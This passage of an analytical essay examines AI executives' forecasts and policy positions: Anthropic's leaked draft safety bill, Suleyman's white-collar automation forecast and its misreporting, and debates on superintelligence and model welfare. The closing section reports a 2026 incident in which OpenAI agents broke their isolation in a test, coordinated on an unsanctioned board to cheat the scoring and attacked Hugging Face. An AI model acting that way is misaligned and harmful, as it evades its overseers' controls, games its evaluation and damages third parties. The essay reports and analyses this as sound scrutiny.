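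Amodei replied in an August 2026 post on X, described in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). He said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. He thought a fairer criticism was that AI companies, including his own, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

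The exemptions address the concern about small companies well. They do less for a start-up trying to catch up with Anthropic, because the start-up would lose its exemption just as it became a serious rival. By that August, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, and it could afford testing that a newcomer might struggle to pay for. Sacks also warned that companies would have to wait for approval of their models while China went ahead without the same rules. Kahn replied that restaurants and carmakers still compete under safety laws, and that China already has some AI rules stricter than America's.

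### The leaked bill

Amodei returned to the comparison with cars and aeroplanes in a June 2026 essay. He proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft, and requiring technical tests for frontier models. He argued, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), that laws that only make companies disclose their safety practices were no longer enough, and he called for "more serious and binding regulation".

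On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each lab and its frontier models. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

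The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A federal judge, not an agency, would make the final decision, as BagheeraAltered (2026) explains in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, and the law would override some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting.

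The draft includes the testing Amodei asked for at lunch, but it differs greatly from how America regulates aeroplanes. A manufacturer must satisfy the aviation regulator before an airline can fly passengers in a new type of aircraft. Under the draft, a lab could release a model unless the government persuaded a judge that disaster was imminent, and a model likely to kill 40 people would fall below the threshold for deaths.

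Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model, and that Anthropic seemed to have put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the company was defending itself against criticism.

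Anthropic at first stood by its leaked AI safety bill. A spokesperson said it represented the proposals the company had been advocating since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Within days the company promised to rewrite part of the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Amodei gave a different account on 7 December, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said some congressional offices had asked for legislative language and his team had gone beyond its intended task. He acknowledged mistakes and said he hadn't read the text. This makes the draft weaker evidence of what he privately wants. But he has argued for regulation more than any other cause in public, so it is strange that he hadn't read his own company's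 draft seven weeks after it leaked.

The draft is also evidence against Sacks's theory. A company seeking regulatory capture would ask for strict rules that its rivals couldn't meet, but safety advocates attacked this bill for being too lenient. The broader suspicion in Thornhill's profile is more plausible, because a high bar for blocking models and fewer state rules would suit Anthropic, OpenAI and Google equally.

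### Where they differ

Amodei can't be as relaxed about a crash as Hassabis. According to Fortune (2026), he told an interviewer in February 2026 that Anthropic was spending cautiously because even a slight miscalculation could ruin it. Google can cover its mistakes with advertising profits, while Anthropic has to commit money to computing power before it knows how much its customers will want. Investors have supported Anthropic so far. It was seeking money at a valuation of $350 billion in January and reached $965 billion in May.

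Amodei's and Hassabis's forecasts for AI are closer than their dates suggest. At Davos, Amodei expected models to do all the work of software developers within a year and "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, but he defines AGI as a system that can do everything a human mind can, and a machine could do Nobel-level work in chemistry without meeting that standard. They disagree about how to get there. Amodei sees no slowdown in progress as companies add computing power, while Hassabis has told interviewers since 2024 that scaling alone won't be enough.

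Hassabis has been much less specific about regulation than Amodei. In June 2026 he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he feared a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs and wanted "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" enough to keep up. Few people would object to either quality. Amodei has named an agency to copy, a body to set the standards and the sort of tests he wants, so his critics could compare the leaked bill with what he had said.

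## Mustafa Suleyman: white-collar work in 12 to 18 months

In February 2026, Suleyman told the FT's editor, Roula Khalaf, in a 21-minute filmed interview that AI would fully automate most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. Several outlets reported this as a prediction that AI would replace office workers. The 12-month mark is only weeks away, while Hassabis's forecasts run to about 2030.

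The video is on YouTube, so anyone can check his words. The fullest written account is Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), a third-party summary. It misspells Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as "Maltbook", so its quotations may contain other errors. OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties* shows that the FT's own article opened with a different subject, Microsoft's plan to build its own frontier models and rely less on OpenAI.

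### His levels of AI

Suleyman divides AGI into stages. "Professional-grade AGI" can do most of what an ordinary professional does in a day. Hassabis's definition is much stricter because it requires every human cognitive ability. At Suleyman's next stage, teams of these professional-grade AGIs can run large institutions.

He also describes a milestone before AGI, "artificial capable intelligence", a term from his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. To reach it, an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million by inventing a product and building a business around it. In a December 2025 podcast, summarized in *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), he said he expected agents to reach it within two years. Two months later he told Khalaf it would happen in 2026.

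| Forecast to the FT, February 2026 | His timing | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| AI turns $100,000 into $1 million | This year | End of 2026 |
| Microsoft releases its own advanced model | "Sometime this year" | End of 2026 |
| AI fully automates most professional tasks | 12 to 18 months | February to August 2027 |
| Teams of AGIs can run large institutions | Two or three years | February 2028 to February 2029 |
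| A real safety incident among communicating agents | Two or three years | February 2028 to February 2029 |

Microsoft has released its first flagship reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, which it announced in June 2026, though Suleyman said it would take time to reach the "absolute frontier". No AI has been widely reported to have passed the $100,000 test, which has less than a month to run. A single success would prove little, because if a thousand people each gave an agent $100,000, one agent might make a million by luck. A human partner could also quietly do the hard parts.

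### What he said about office work

Suleyman predicted that AI would reach "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He said of "white-collar work, where you're sitting down at a computer", that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" and gave the time frame as "within the next 12 to 18 months". His examples were lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes the whole passage. TechRadar has the same words with a "you know" in the middle, which suggests that someone there listened to the recording.

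"Those tasks" refers to the "professional tasks" of the first sentence. But everything in between is about occupations, such as lawyer, so a listener could easily miss that he means tasks rather than whole jobs. "Most" implies that people would still do some of the tasks. "Fully" is the strongest word in the passage, because a task isn't fully automated if somebody still has to check the result.

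Elsewhere in the interview he described two jobs that would change but survive. He said software engineers already used AI to write the vast majority of their code and now spent their time on reviewing, design and debugging. Diagnosis would become "a largely solved problem", he said, and doctors would concentrate on treatment and emotional support. Both examples suggest that he was predicting the automation of tasks, not whole jobs. They also weaken his claim that the tasks would be "fully" automated, since an engineer who debugs the AI's code is still doing part of the work.

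### From tasks to jobs

The Decoder, a news site unrelated to the podcast Decoder, kept both of his qualifications, "most" and "tasks", in its headline, "'Most' white-collar tasks will be automated in 18 months". The FT also kept "tasks". The podcast's notes, in The Verge's *Microsoft AI chief thinks superintelligence is near, but won't take your job* (2026), link to an FT item about "18 months until white-collar tasks automated by AI".

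Other headlines were looser. The headline of Angelo's (2026) *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, in Fortune, continued "for all white-collar work to be automated by AI", changing "most" to "all" and "tasks" to "work". 3DTested's *Microsoft’s AI boss says AI can replace every white-collar job* went further, although its first sentence refers to "most white-collar work". TechFinitive's *Microsoft’s head of AI says office workers will be obsolete by 2026* applied the forecast to workers rather than their tasks and brought the deadline forward to 2026, which had already begun. The article itself is sceptical of the forecast.

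IBTimes UK's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Issues 18-Month Warning for Office Workers* reported his timeline accurately but said he had spoken "with no caveats worth mentioning". That overlooks his qualifier "most" and what he said about doctors and engineers.

### "I said tasks"

On 8 June 2026 Nilay Patel, the host of Decoder, read the sentence back to Suleyman and asked whether that was still his timeline. "I said tasks. So that does not mean jobs," Suleyman replied. He said labour economists have long treated a job as a bundle of tasks, and that AI would take over the routine ones, such as sending an email or putting together a PowerPoint, leaving people more time for creative work and judgment. The transcript is in The Verge's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*.

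Patel wasn't satisfied. He pointed out that the original sentence named whole occupations rather than small administrative tasks, and implied that the practice of law would look completely different within a year. Suleyman suggested that his distinction had been "maybe too nuanced even for the Financial Times", but the FT had kept the word.

Suleyman is right that he said "tasks", and the outlets that wrote "jobs" changed his meaning. But his later examples, such as sending an email, were much simpler than the work his original claim covered. "Most, if not all, professional tasks" must include drafting a contract and auditing a company's accounts. Patel asked about the timeline twice, and Suleyman neither repeated the 12 to 18 months nor withdrew it. He said only that such work would "increasingly" become automated. When Patel asked whether political pushback had changed how he talked about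 AI, Suleyman said his views were the same as six months earlier.

His phrasing also made it easy to infer job losses from the automation of tasks. If AI took over 60% of the work of ten lawyers, four could do the rest, and the firm would need the other six only if cheaper legal work attracted more clients or it found new things for them to do. Suleyman told Patel that earlier time-saving technology had made people busier, and he may be right that this will happen again. But that is a separate forecast about demand, which his famous sentence doesn't include. "Most tasks" might also make up only a small part of the working day if the automated tasks are short.

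Some reports of the clarification were misleading in the opposite direction. The Verge's *Microsoft AI chief walks back comments about AI taking over white-collar work* treated it as a retreat, as did the headline of Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*, though the article acknowledged that people had apparently misunderstood Suleyman. Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* was the least accurate, because Suleyman had told Patel that AI would go on to automate "more and more of this work, tasks, jobs, roles", and that only the timing was open to argument.

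### The case against the forecast

Suleyman's main evidence is the growth of computing power. By his figures, the computing power used to train models has grown a trillionfold in 15 years and will grow another thousandfold in the next three. He says performance improves in a "log-linear" way, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing power raises test scores by about the same amount. At the projected rate, computing power would grow roughly 30-fold in 18 months, equivalent to about one and a half tenfold increases. He didn't explain how many tenfold increases it would take to get from good test scores to doing an accountant's daily work.

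Patel doubted that progress in coding would carry over to other professions. He said a computer can run a program to see whether it works, but no machine can check a legal brief that way, and a lawyer who gets one wrong may have to answer to a judge. Suleyman replied that good software also depends on taste and judgment, and that chatbots had learned to hold a conversation even though no computer can mark one right or wrong. His reply is a reasonable argument that AI can learn such skills, but a weaker argument for full automation, because a chatbot's small mistakes usually do much less harm than a lawyer's.

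Michael Davis, a research fellow in law writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), accused Suleyman of hype. He called him "no stranger to hyperbole" and said AI's promoters benefit from the vagueness of words such as "intelligence" and "autonomy". He also thought the tasks Suleyman had in mind were dull, such as writing documents, filling in spreadsheets and looking things up. If so, the forecast is less impressive but more likely to come true.

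Davis was writing on 22 May because the business and technology press had begun to repeat the forecast that week, three months after the interview. He called the coverage "Metaslop". One reprint, the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft AI chief says white-collar work will be automated by 18 months*, carries Fortune's text but dates the interview to "earlier this year" and leaves the 18 months unchanged. A reader counting from late May would expect the change by November 2027, three months after Suleyman's deadline.

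James Manyika, a Google executive who has studied automation for about a decade, is also unconvinced. In Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, he says people were already making such predictions two years ago, with a two-year deadline. Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs allowed up to five years, so its deadline is further off.

Angelo collected some measurements, nearly all of them from 2025:

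- Thomson Reuters found lawyers, accountants and auditors trying AI on specific jobs such as document review, with marginal gains in productivity.
- METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that software developers took about 20% longer over their tasks when they used AI.
- Profit margins at the big technology companies rose by more than 20% in the last quarter of the year, while those in the broader Bloomberg 500 index hardly moved, according to Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo.
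- The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked about 55,000 job cuts to AI over the year.

These figures show that AI had barely changed most offices when Suleyman made his forecast, but they are a poor guide to December 2026. The METR result in particular is out of date, because coding agents have improved greatly since the developers in that study used them. None of the four measures the share of professional tasks that AI completes without help, which is what he predicted.

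Ten months after the interview, his earliest date is two months away and his latest is eight. Whether he turns out to be right may depend on whether people test for professional-level performance or full automation. By August 2027, AI could well perform most of these tasks as well as a professional does, at least in trials. But the tasks would be "fully automated" only if law firms and accountants also stopped checking its work, and they have good reasons to be slow to do that even if the models are excellent.

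### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman also discussed control of AI. In November 2025 he set up a team at Microsoft to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* defines this as very advanced AI that always works in service of "people and humanity". It should solve particular problems, mostly within one field, and have limited autonomy. His main example is medicine. He told Khalaf that AI would diagnose difficult cases more accurately and cheaply than a panel of doctors. Fortune (2025) described the industry's talk of superintelligence as "better marketing than science".

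Suleyman told the FT that some other labs assume a superintelligence smarter than all of humanity is "both inevitable and even desirable", though it would probably be very hard to control. He singled out Elon Musk's vision of AI that conquers resources on other planets, and wondered why such a system would preserve humans. He said Microsoft would build only what it was sure it could control. He had already promised, in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), to stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us", and called this "kind of a novel position in the industry".

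Suleyman's position on safety is less novel than he suggests. Altman told the FT that there might be times to hold back, and OpenAI has since cancelled a model that fell short in safety tests. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous models. Suleyman could criticise both men for racing towards systems nobody knows how to control, but Microsoft is in the same race, and he hasn't explained how it would determine that a system is safe.

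His definitions don't fit together well either. He told Patel that a superintelligence is a general-purpose learner that can immediately understand a completely new field. An AI limited to medicine might be safer, but it wouldn't be a superintelligence by that definition.

### Could a model be conscious?

Suleyman told Khalaf that "the most concerning thing" was the movement for model welfare, which holds that people may owe moral consideration to AI systems. He named Anthropic as a lab where the belief was growing. He said the idea was "totally without merit or basis" and could end with people "not being prepared to turn these things off". He had warned in August 2025 about "seemingly conscious AI", which could convince people that it has feelings. Fortune (2025) cited the early example of Blake Lemoine, an engineer who announced in 2022 that Google's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google found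 no evidence for this and later fired him.

On Decoder he argued that models can't be conscious because consciousness depends on the ability to suffer, and suffering is biological. Animals evolved a sense of pain, he said, and models have nothing like it. He also complained that Anthropic speculates about Claude's welfare in the constitution it uses to train the model, so Claude absorbs those ideas about itself.

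Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude is conscious. Patel described the company as unwilling to say either way. If nobody can rule out that a model suffers, some precautions that take little effort may be sensible. Many philosophers also reject Suleyman's biological premise, because they think consciousness depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. On the off switch, Anthropic's announcement *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) says that Claude should generally put safety first, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight.

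Suleyman mixes two arguments. Believing that models are conscious might be dangerous, but that doesn't make the belief false. His point about training is stronger. If a developer trains a model on texts that discuss its possible feelings, what the model later writes about its feelings is poor evidence that it has any.

### The agents' message board

Moltbook had opened shortly before the FT interview, and 1.5 million AI agents joined within a week. Suleyman told Khalaf that the agents had invented a religion, discussed how to acquire resources and begun writing in a simple cipher. He knew that people had prompted much of this, but he still thought it deserved attention and predicted that "a real one of those" would come within two or three years.

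Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete, which OpenAI hadn't intended.

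One of the investigators admits in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they had expected something much smaller, such as a single agent behind the attack or a test OpenAI had designed for groups.

Suleyman had expected agents to be writing their own code and using outside services within "a year or two years' time", but they were already doing both in July. Their goal was narrower than the ones he had described on Moltbook, since they were trying to get a passing score and had no evident plan to gather resources for their own sake. But the case raises doubts about his promise to build only what Microsoft can control, because OpenAI had also believed that its agents were isolated.

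He had told Khalaf there was no mechanism for managing such an incident in the public interest. After this one, OpenAI let the three researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that they had noted any important cuts. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company still hadn't disclosed some things. The researchers called the arrangement an excellent precedent, but it depended on OpenAI's agreement.
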